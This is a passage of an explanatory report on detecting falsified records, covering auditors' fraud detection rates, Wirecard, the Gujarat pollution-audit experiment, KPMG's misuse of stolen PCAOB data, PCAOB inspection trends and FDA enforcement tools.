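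The test is also poor at detecting a small number of false entries. Suppose the processor-hours of the 10,000 jobs follow Benford's law, and the developer invents figures for 20 of them that all begin with 9. The expected number of entries beginning with 9 would rise from about 458 to about 477. Records with no false entries would contain at least that many nearly one time in five. If the developer invented 200 such figures, the expected number would be about 648, and the auditor would almost certainly notice. Deleting jobs at random would leave the proportions roughly unchanged, so the test would not reveal those omissions either.

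## How much accounting fraud do auditors detect?

An auditor whose sample includes a false record must still recognise and report it. Evidence on large American companies suggests auditors publicly expose only a few per cent of frauds, although that estimate depends on strong assumptions.

### What an auditor promises

The PCAOB's standard on fraud, *AS 2401*, requires the auditor of an American listed company to plan and perform the audit to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* describes this as "a high level of assurance", but an auditor can follow every standard and still miss a fraud, especially if managers have forged documents.

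The duty also covers only frauds that make the accounts materially wrong, through false reporting or theft of the company's assets. It would not normally cover a clerk's theft of $20,000 from a company with $1 billion in profits. According to the SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, federal law also requires each audit to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the figures.

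Standard-setters have recently asked auditors to do more about fraud without changing this basic promise. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets standards for audits outside the PCAOB's remit, has approved a standard with more specific fraud procedures. The objective is still reasonable assurance, and management remains primarily responsible for preventing and detecting fraud, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors' Role in Detecting Fraud*. The revised international standard also calls for more scepticism, but it does not turn every audit into a forensic investigation, according to accounting firm Crowe's guide *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*. The PCAOB opened a project to consider revising AS 2401.

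### Who exposed the large American frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. Lawyers sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, so the list should include nearly every important fraud that became public. The researchers removed weak cases, such as those that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases, including Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled before a verdict and almost never admitted wrongdoing.

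The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who started the events that exposed the fraud. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower. They excluded frauds revealed by a company's own management or board, which left 152 cases.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
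| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as health or energy agencies | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors exposed about 16 of these frauds. Weighting each case by its fines and settlements lowers the auditors' share to 7 per cent and raises the media's to 24 per cent, probably because journalists gain most from exposing big scandals. The table may understate the role of employees, since some could have secretly tipped off journalists.

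These shares alone are not a fair measure of auditors. If an auditor finds a false entry and the company corrects it before publishing its accounts, no fraud becomes public and no shareholder sues. In addition, about a third of the cases involved a company's failure to disclose some other offence. For example, the auction house Sotheby's had fixed prices with its rival Christie's, and an auditor could have checked every invoice at Sotheby's without discovering that.

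Auditors had more access to the companies' records than journalists or short sellers did, but they exposed fewer frauds than either group. One explanation is that auditors depend on the companies they examine for information. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm, who said that an audit attests to the accuracy of accounts "based on information that the company itself provides". Auditors also had little to gain from exposing a fraud. Half of those who exposed one lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way.

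Auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. This suggests auditors can find more fraud when they have stronger reasons to look for it. Some of the increase may have come from auditors who were taking over clients from Arthur Andersen, Enron's disgraced audit firm, and so had unusual reason to be suspicious.

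### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, attributes a much smaller share of detected fraud to auditors. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own organisations, in 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audit departments found 15 per cent and outside auditors about 2 per cent. Outside auditors found no more than 4 per cent in any region, although 83 per cent of the organisations had an outside audit of their financial statements.

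But most of these cases are a poor test of an outside audit. Ninety per cent involved theft or misuse of an organisation's assets, and the median loss was $104,000, which would often be too small to make the accounts materially wrong. Only 6 per cent involved false financial statements. The survey also asked each investigator for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Only 2 per cent of respondents worked mainly as external auditors, so the survey may miss some of the frauds that audit firms found.

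The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. For false financial statements, the median was 24 months, long enough to include at least one audit at any organisation audited annually. The true figures are probably higher, because the survey covers only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. It therefore excludes schemes that have run for years without being detected.

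### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen audited roughly a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. After the Enron scandal broke that autumn, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who feared inheriting another Enron. Journalists and short sellers were also searching the same companies for the next scandal.

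The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies could not have expected the extra scrutiny when they began their frauds, so it could not have deterred them.

Suppose a fraction *f* of companies commit fraud and a fraction *d* of those frauds come to light. The share of companies that get caught is then *f* × *d*. If fraud was equally common in both groups, *f* cancels out when one share is divided by the other:

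(*f* × *d*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ) ÷ (*f* × *d* under scrutiny) = *d*ₙₒᵣₘₐₗ ÷ *d* under scrutiny

If the scrutiny uncovered every fraud at the former Andersen clients, the denominator is 1 and the ratio equals the normal detection rate. Suppose two groups of 1,000 companies have 100 frauds per group, and investigators find all 100 in the first group but only 33 in the second, which gets normal scrutiny. Someone who knew only those two counts could divide 33 by 100 and correctly conclude that about a third of frauds are normally detected.

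The researchers made this calculation with four measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated normal detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors exposed, directly or through a qualified opinion | 21 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases on accounting | 59 | 52% |

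Their best estimate, from pooling the first two measures, is that 33 per cent of frauds are detected, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. They prefer these measures because a new auditor is more likely to find false accounts than an offence such as price-fixing. In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10 per cent committing such fraud, whether or not it was detected. University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* notes that earlier research had put the figure between 10 and 18 per cent.

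The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The researchers checked this with eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients did not look worse on any of them. The results also changed little when they left out particular industries or regions. When they repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, they found no difference between the groups. These checks are good but not conclusive, because they rely on caught frauds and statistical warning signs, and hidden fraud could have differed between the groups without affecting either.

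The assumption that scrutiny found all the fraud is almost certainly false. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to another firm, and these partners had less reason to expose their own past mistakes. Other companies also faced more suspicion than usual after Enron, which would make the two groups look more alike. Both problems would make the normal detection rate look higher than it is, so the researchers treat one third as an upper limit.

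If the assumptions fail, the normal detection rate equals the observed ratio multiplied by the share of frauds found under scrutiny and by how common fraud was at Andersen's clients relative to other companies. If scrutiny found only 80 per cent of the frauds, the normal detection rate would be about 26 per cent. If fraud was also one and a half times as common at Andersen's clients, the rate would be about 40 per cent. One third is therefore an upper limit only if fraud was no more common at Andersen's clients than at other companies.

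The pooled estimate includes eight times as many corrected accounts as frauds exposed by auditors, and a company can correct its accounts without having meant to deceive anyone. A new auditor might also insist on a correction because it disagreed with Andersen's judgement on a difficult question. The estimate based only on frauds exposed by auditors uses far fewer cases. The published ratio implies about 7 among the former Andersen clients and 14 among the rest. With two fewer among the former clients, that estimate would have been 41 per cent instead of 29.

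Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of how much fraud auditors expose. Auditors exposed about 16 of the 216 public frauds, or 7 per cent, and about 10 per cent if we leave out those that the companies revealed themselves. If only a third of all frauds become public, auditors exposed about 2 to 4 per cent of the total. If we use the higher share of public frauds that auditors exposed after Enron, the figure would be about 8 per cent. These numbers come from large American companies two decades ago and leave out any fraud that an auditor stopped quietly or that a manager never attempted for fear of the audit.

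### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, the German payments company, got past its auditor's confirmation requests for years. When it joined Germany's leading share index in September 2018, it was worth €24.6 billion, according to Fortune (2020). It said that partners handled its business in Asian countries where it had no licence to process payments, and that a trustee held cash from this business in escrow accounts. Fortune reports that Wirecard first said these accounts were at OCBC Bank in Singapore, then said in 2019 that they had moved to the Philippines.

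Wirecard's auditor, EY, nearly discovered the fraud in 2016. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes the Munich court testimony of Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive. The trustee, Citadelle, had sent a reply that did not confirm the expected balance. Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle emailed Wirecard the same day to confirm that it held €150 million. A senior finance colleague later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

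This exchange should have worried an auditor because Wirecard's own accountant had explained away the unfavorable reply, and the favorable one went to Wirecard instead of directly to EY. OCBC, the bank that supposedly held the money, could have given better evidence than Citadelle, which was only the trustee. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there, so a direct answer from the bank would probably have ended the fraud. Instead, Bellenhaus told the judges, he created fake bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name in later years.

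In October 2018, a member of Wirecard's legal team in Singapore took thousands of internal emails to the *Financial Times*, according to Ciferi, a site about auditing. Germany's financial regulator responded by investigating the newspaper for market manipulation.

In late 2019, another accounting firm, KPMG, began a special audit. According to the news site Silicon Canals, Wirecard gave KPMG copies and scans that had passed through intermediaries, and KPMG tried for months to get original confirmations from the banks but failed. In early 2020, von Erffa forged documents about a €50 million payment, and KPMG and EY both received them. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) cites people familiar with the case who said he later admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that the cash existed.

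EY had seen statements for the Philippine accounts too. The Philippine Star (2020) reports that in June 2020 the two banks named on the statements told EY they could not match the account numbers to any account. Wirecard announced on 18 June that EY had identified "spurious balance confirmations", and both banks said Wirecard had never been a client. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later, after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash did not exist.

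The auditor's own check with the banks helped expose the fraud, but only after a whistleblower, a newspaper and a second accounting firm had raised doubts. The PCAOB's rule that banks should reply directly to the auditor addresses this weakness, though it did not govern this German audit.

Even a document from inside a real bank might have been false. Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* reports that, according to the Philippine central bank governor, a marketing officer at BDO, one of the two Philippine banks, had fabricated a certificate for EY Germany. An auditor who wrote to that officer would have received a false answer on genuine letterhead. To guard against this, auditors need to find the bank's contact details themselves and write to a department with access to its account records.

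### Do rewards and protection bring more people forward?

Employees expose more frauds than auditors do, so a government might detect more fraud by encouraging them to report it. Many employees have good reason to stay silent. Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could identify in their 2010 paper, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. More than a third of employee whistleblowers did not give their names.

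A large reward may outweigh these risks. Under the False Claims Act, which Dinesh Thakur used in the Ranbaxy case, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The law applies most often in industries that sell to the government, such as healthcare, so Dyck and colleagues tested whether rewards work by comparing healthcare with other industries. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries.

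The gap is large and statistically significant, but judging from the shares, the sample had only about 20 healthcare cases. Healthcare workers might also speak up more often for other reasons, such as concern for patients. The researchers found no similar pattern in other regulated industries, and the gap remained after they accounted for the number of management layers in each industry's companies. Money is therefore a plausible explanation, although a comparison between industries can't prove it.

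Rewards might also encourage false accusations. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this, since a smaller share of healthcare lawsuits ended in dismissal or a settlement below $3 million. They recommended extending rewards to corporate fraud generally. Congress created an SEC reward programme later in 2010, so their cases can't be used to judge how well it works.

The evidence for legal protection is weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees who report fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed a larger share of frauds afterwards. They could easily have missed a modest effect, because they had only about two and a half years of data under the new law and few employee cases. Protection may also do less than a reward because a lawsuit cannot easily restore someone's career. The lawyer for one whistleblower at Xerox predicted that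 his client would never work in corporate America again.

ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that offered rewards and 12 months at those that did not. Only 14 per cent of the victim organisations offered them, and the difference in median losses was small, at $100,000 compared with $108,000. Larger organisations were about three times as likely to offer rewards as those with fewer than 100 employees, and they were also more likely to have each of the other controls in the survey. Better controls in general could therefore explain the shorter duration.

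In the same survey, ACFE appears to exaggerate the effect of training staff to recognise fraud. It found that 71 per cent of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud had received training, and concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to provide such a tip. But 67 per cent of the victim organisations trained their employees, so trained people would have supplied most of the tips even if training had no effect.

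## What keeps auditors and inspectors honest?

Half of the auditors who exposed large American frauds lost the client within about a year. A company can easily drop its auditor because it usually chooses and pays the auditor itself. At American listed companies, a board committee chooses the auditor rather than the managers doing so, but the company still pays the fee. An auditor known for leniency may therefore win more business than a strict one.

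Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors under the PCAOB's supervision and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients, but companies still paid for their own audits. Three former SEC chairmen had argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that requirement.

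### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules are strict. Auditors must requalify every two years, may not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for a false report.

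Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Most of the plants that Duflo and colleagues studied made textiles, and they estimated that a full audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, or $480.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 plants that needed these audits in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half to the new system for 2009 and 2010. They chose each of those plants' auditors by lot. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the findings. Engineering colleges then re-measured a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half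 of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59 per cent above the limit and only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors were apparently inventing figures that would pass without looking too good. Plants knew when their auditor was coming and might have run their filters harder that day, but this would not easily explain why so many results fell just under the limit.

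Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors were 29 percentage points more likely than the colleges to report a reading as within the limit. The new system cut this gap by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the experiment. In both groups, about 30 per cent of plants submitted no audit in a given year, but adjusting for this did not change the conclusion.

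Pollution also fell at plants under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at the other plants. This estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

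The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the time it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. Accurate audits changed what plants did mainly where the plants were likely to be punished.

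The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but faces no checks can keep the money without doing better audits. If companies still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with random checks. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, since reported pollution jumped under the new system just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the jump.

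Two years is also a short test, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors they were checking. Financial auditors need time to learn a large company's books, so the researchers suggest that a regulator could assign them for several years at a time. A financial audit is also harder to check than a pollution reading, because it consists of many judgements that no laboratory can verify.

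### What auditors must write down

American regulators check a financial audit mainly by reading the auditor's working papers, the file that supports the audit opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires these papers to show what the audit team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded, clearly enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand. They must also show that the work "was in fact performed", who did it, who reviewed it and when. Most of these requirements are similar to the ALCOA principles that drug inspectors use.

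The auditor must complete the file by a deadline. After that, according to Open Exam Prep's study guide *3.3 Audit Documentation and Quality Management*, the auditor may not delete anything until the retention period ends (seven years for listed companies). The auditor may still add documents, but each addition must carry its date, its author's name and a reason. A later reader can then tell what the file contained when the team closed it and what the team added afterwards.

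The PCAOB voted in 2024 to shorten the deadline for assembling final audit documentation from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). Electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones. The shorter period also leaves less opportunity for improper changes (Bramwell, *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*).

### BF Borgers and KPMG

A deadline doesn't prevent auditors from creating false files. In May 2024, the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with failures affecting more than 1,500 company filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to SEC (2024), staff acting on Borgers's instructions copied working papers from a client's earlier audits, changed the dates and presented them as the current year's work.

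These papers regularly described planning meetings that never took place. They also falsely stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had approved the work. An audit firm may not issue its report without that second review. Over the period, 369 clients made filings that relied on the firm's work. The SEC found that at least 75 per cent of those filings included audits or reviews that broke PCAOB standards.

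The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted a permanent ban from auditing companies that report to the SEC. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. The case shows that a signature and a date can prove very little. An inspector who read one year's file might have found every required page in it, but would have had a much better chance of noticing the copying by comparing two years' files, because only the dates differed.

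KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, altered working papers for audits it had actually carried out. PCAOB inspectors had found many problems in its work, and its senior staff were under pressure to improve the results. They obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), they then ran a programme to review and revise the working papers for some of those audits after KPMG had issued its opinions.

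The lists came from PCAOB employees seeking jobs at KPMG, according to Debevoise's *KPMG Agrees to $50 Million Settlement for Using Stolen PCAOB Data* (2019). Moreno writes in *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data* that the scheme substantially improved the firm's inspection results. KPMG admitted the facts in the SEC's order.

The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had cheated on internal exams, some of which tested training the SEC had ordered because of earlier audit failures. Partners sent each other the answers. Some staff discovered they could lower the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and at times passed with fewer than 25 per cent of their answers correct. Despite the cheating, the SEC would have seen a record of passing scores.

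### Leaked plans and company cars

The FDA had similar trouble in India, where drug companies arranged investigators' travel, and hotel workers and the FDA's own office staff leaked the investigators' plans. Drug companies want to know the date of a visit so that they can prepare their records in time. Large audit firms like KPMG already expect inspectors every year, but they can't clean up the papers for every client, so they want to know which files the inspectors will open.

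If the PCAOB chose files only after auditors had closed them, a stolen list would be worth much less, because auditors would have to record a date and a reason for any later change. The FDA can't protect an inspection date this way, so it has to limit how many people know about the trip.

In May 2025 the FDA promised clearer rules on refusing lodging and transport from companies. These should reduce the influence of favours, since an investigator who has accepted a week of hotels and drivers may find it awkward to write a harsh report. They should also help keep inspection dates secret, because a company that books the hotel knows when the investigator will arrive. But they would not have stopped the leaks from hotel workers or from the FDA's own office.

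### What the PCAOB's inspections find

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. It inspects other firms at least once every three years. The most widely used measure of the results is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency". George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, explains in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that this means the firm issued an opinion on the company's accounts or its controls over financial reporting without having obtained enough appropriate evidence to support it.

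In 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms and found deficiencies in 23 per cent, down from 38 per cent in 2024 (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms (the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton) | 26% | 13% |
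| Other US firms with annual inspections | 52% | 18% |
| US firms with inspections every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Audits of stockbrokers did much worse. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that 66 per cent were flagged for faults in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent.

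An audit is deficient when the auditor had too little evidence to vouch for the company's accounts, even if the accounts were correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that inspection findings show how firms comply with professional standards and are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. This point is sound, though the center has reason to stress it because it represents audit firms.

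A clean inspection doesn't show that the company is honest. Inspectors see only part of the file that the auditor prepared. If a company deceived its auditor with a good forgery, the working papers could be complete even though the accounts were false.

### The PCAOB's political position

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB therefore keeps its legal powers and its duty to inspect audit firms and publish reports on them. The SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, has changed it in other ways.

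PCAOB chair Erica Williams left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, according to Canadian Accountant. The PCAOB's budget was then cut by 9 per cent and its staff by about 5 per cent, and board members' pay fell by roughly half. A new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026, and by August only one member of the previous board remained.

US audit enforcement slowed sharply in 2025. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 actions over audit work before the board's chair, Erica Williams, left and five in the rest of the year, a fall from about four a month to one. A change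 of leadership would slow any regulator for a while, so the figures for 2026 will be more informative.

The new board is also reconsidering its rules. In June, Logothetis set out plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). That month, the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August, it was preparing to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

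Kramer doubts that the Big Four improved as much in 2025 as the inspection reports suggest. EY's deficiency rate fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, Kramer puts the odds of EY's latest fall happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. If the Big Four's combined rate had followed its earlier trend, it would have been 14 to 17 per cent in 2025 instead of 8.

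Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. Audit firms can challenge a draft report before the PCAOB publishes it, and one law firm told them in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to do so. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Logothetis and the SEC's chief accountant used to work at EY, and Kramer asks whether they stayed out of any decision about EY's report. Kramer admits that this is all speculation about a confidential process.

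The low odds make luck an unlikely explanation, provided that inspectors chose audits in the same way in both years. If they chose easier ones in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any improvement or interference, much as the FDA's rate of serious findings rose when it stopped visiting plants that were likely to pass. The rate also fell from 52 to 18 per cent at the smaller American firms with annual inspections, which have far less political influence than the Big Four. That counts against a special favour to the Big Four and fits more easily with better auditing or gentler inspections at all firms.

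The companies that hire these auditors could find out more. The law keeps draft reports confidential, but an audit firm may discuss its own findings with a client's audit committee. Kramer suggests that committees ask which findings were in the draft report but not the final one, and why. In October 2026, Logothetis said that the PCAOB was still working to identify what had produced the better results.

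## What happens to companies caught falsifying records?

The FDA usually gives a drug company caught with false records a chance to correct the problem before taking it to court. It can also block the company's imports or stop reviewing its new products without a court order. Criminal law matters more for listed companies, and since 2002 American executives have risked prison if they certify accounts they know to be false. In both fields, the evidence that the penalties prevent falsification is weak.

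### From inspection to court

Form 483, the list of problems that investigators leave with a company, is provisional. According to the FDA, investigators write down only what they saw and leave out anything of uncertain significance. Officials then read the form alongside a fuller inspection report, the evidence from the site and the company's reply. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that FDA draft guidance describes the written reply as potentially the main factor in deciding whether to take further action.

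The next step may be a warning letter. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual Chapter 4* (2024) calls these letters informal and advisory. They don't commit the agency to further action, and the FDA doesn't regard them as decisions that a company can challenge in court. The agency generally doesn't send one if the company has already fixed the violations.

This approach is poorly suited to deliberate falsification, because a company can't undo a lie the way it can repair a leaking roof. The manual therefore excludes wilful false statements to the government from warning letters. Such statements are a felony under 18 U.S.C. 1001, and prosecutors can charge them without notice. Warning letters still describe many falsified results, but the FDA treats these as CGMP violations, so it doesn't have to prove who lied or why.

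For a foreign plant, the FDA can also issue an import alert, which notifies staff at the border that the agency already has enough evidence to detain a product without examining it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A shipment only has to *appear* adulterated to meet the legal test. Import alerts don't work against an American plant because its drugs don't cross the border. To stop that plant's sales, the FDA generally has to ask a court to seize the drugs or grant an injunction.

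The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual Chapter 6* (2021) recommends injunctions for urgent health hazards and for long-standing violations that have harmed nobody but that the company hasn't corrected. The company can accept a consent decree, as Ranbaxy did, or go to trial, where the government must show that its case is more likely true than not. A permanent injunction lasts until a court dissolves it, and a company that violates it may be in contempt. Evidence for a preliminary injunction should be no more than 60 days old, so investigators who discover an old fraud may have to inspect the plant again.

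The FDA also tries to name the responsible managers as defendants, although the law doesn't require it. It expects this to make those managers more interested in fixing the problem and managers elsewhere more careful. Naming them also makes it harder for a company to escape the order by changing its name.

If a violation is intentional or flagrant, the FDA can skip the earlier steps and seek prosecution. Executives can be guilty of a misdemeanour under the drug law even if they didn't know about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. Prosecutors don't always use this power, and they charged no executives in the Ranbaxy case.

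### The Application Integrity Policy

Drug companies depend on getting new products approved, which gives the FDA another way to punish false data. In July 1988, a House subcommittee began investigating generic drug makers and FDA staff. By July 1991, the investigations had found that four FDA employees took illegal gratuities and 11 companies falsified data in their applications, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). The agency responded with what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy.

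If a company's misconduct raises a significant question about its data, the FDA generally pauses scientific review of the affected applications until it has checked whether the data are reliable. If it finds fraudulent data that make an application unreliable, it ordinarily refuses the application or moves to withdraw any approval already given. The company then has to submit a new application instead of correcting the old one with better data. The new application has to identify what was false in the original, and the company's most senior responsible executive should certify that the new one is true.

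The company must also remove everyone who was or may have been involved from any authority over FDA matters, and hire outside consultants to help look for other false data. The consultants should send their reports to the FDA and the company at the same time, so that managers can't soften them first. The FDA then reinspects and looks for positive evidence that the data are reliable. This means the company has to show that its records are true, whereas in an ordinary inspection investigators have to find the false ones. One fraud can also delay applications that contain no false data.

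The FDA has used this power sparingly. Its *Application Integrity Policy List* names 11 firms, five of them out of business. Only four are on the drug centre's part of the list, including Ranbaxy, which the FDA added in February 2009 for its Paonta Sahib plant. The list's revision history shows no additions since October 2011, and Sun, Ipca and Wockhardt are not on it. One possible reason is that the FDA can get some of the same effect with less work by announcing in a warning letter that it may withhold new approvals. Getting off the list can take years. Applied Biotech took more than five, and Hill Dermaceuticals took ten.

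### Refusing to hand over records

To discourage companies from hiding bad records, the law treats refusing to show them to the FDA as a violation in itself. Under section 501(j) of the drug law, a drug counts as adulterated if the plant's owner delays, denies or limits an inspection, and the FDA generally keeps detaining the company's drugs until the agency completes an inspection. Refusing access to records is also a prohibited act, and section 704(a)(4) lets the FDA request records without visiting the plant.

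The FDA's *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026) describes a recent refusal to provide records. The company, a Chinese maker of over-the-counter drugs, told the FDA in 2023 that it had no plans to sell to the United States. It registered again in June 2025 and resumed shipments the next month. On 20 January 2026, the FDA emailed a request for records and got no answer. After a second request, the company's American agent asked for an extension until 5 March. The FDA gave it until 17 February and again got no answer. The FDA then sent a written request by courier, and the courier confirmed delivery. The FDA put all the company's drugs on an import alert on 3 June and issued the warning letter on 15 June.

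The FDA blocked the company's drugs, saying that without the records it had no indication of how well the company controlled quality. It did not allege that the drugs were contaminated or that the records were false. If refusing to provide records carried a much lighter penalty than falsifying them, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse.

Hartmann and Oestreich (2026), in *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters*, counted 22 letters that followed such requests, 13 of them to companies in China. Twenty of the letters mentioned an import alert, and one of the other two went to a company in Puerto Rico, where an import alert can't apply. Some of the 22 companies may have sent records that revealed other problems, so not every letter necessarily followed a refusal. They also found that only 135 of the year's 303 letters about drugs and biologics followed an inspection. Nearly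 half of the 303 came from reviews of websites, labels and advertising, so the total is a poor guide to how many factories had bad records.

### Certifying the accounts

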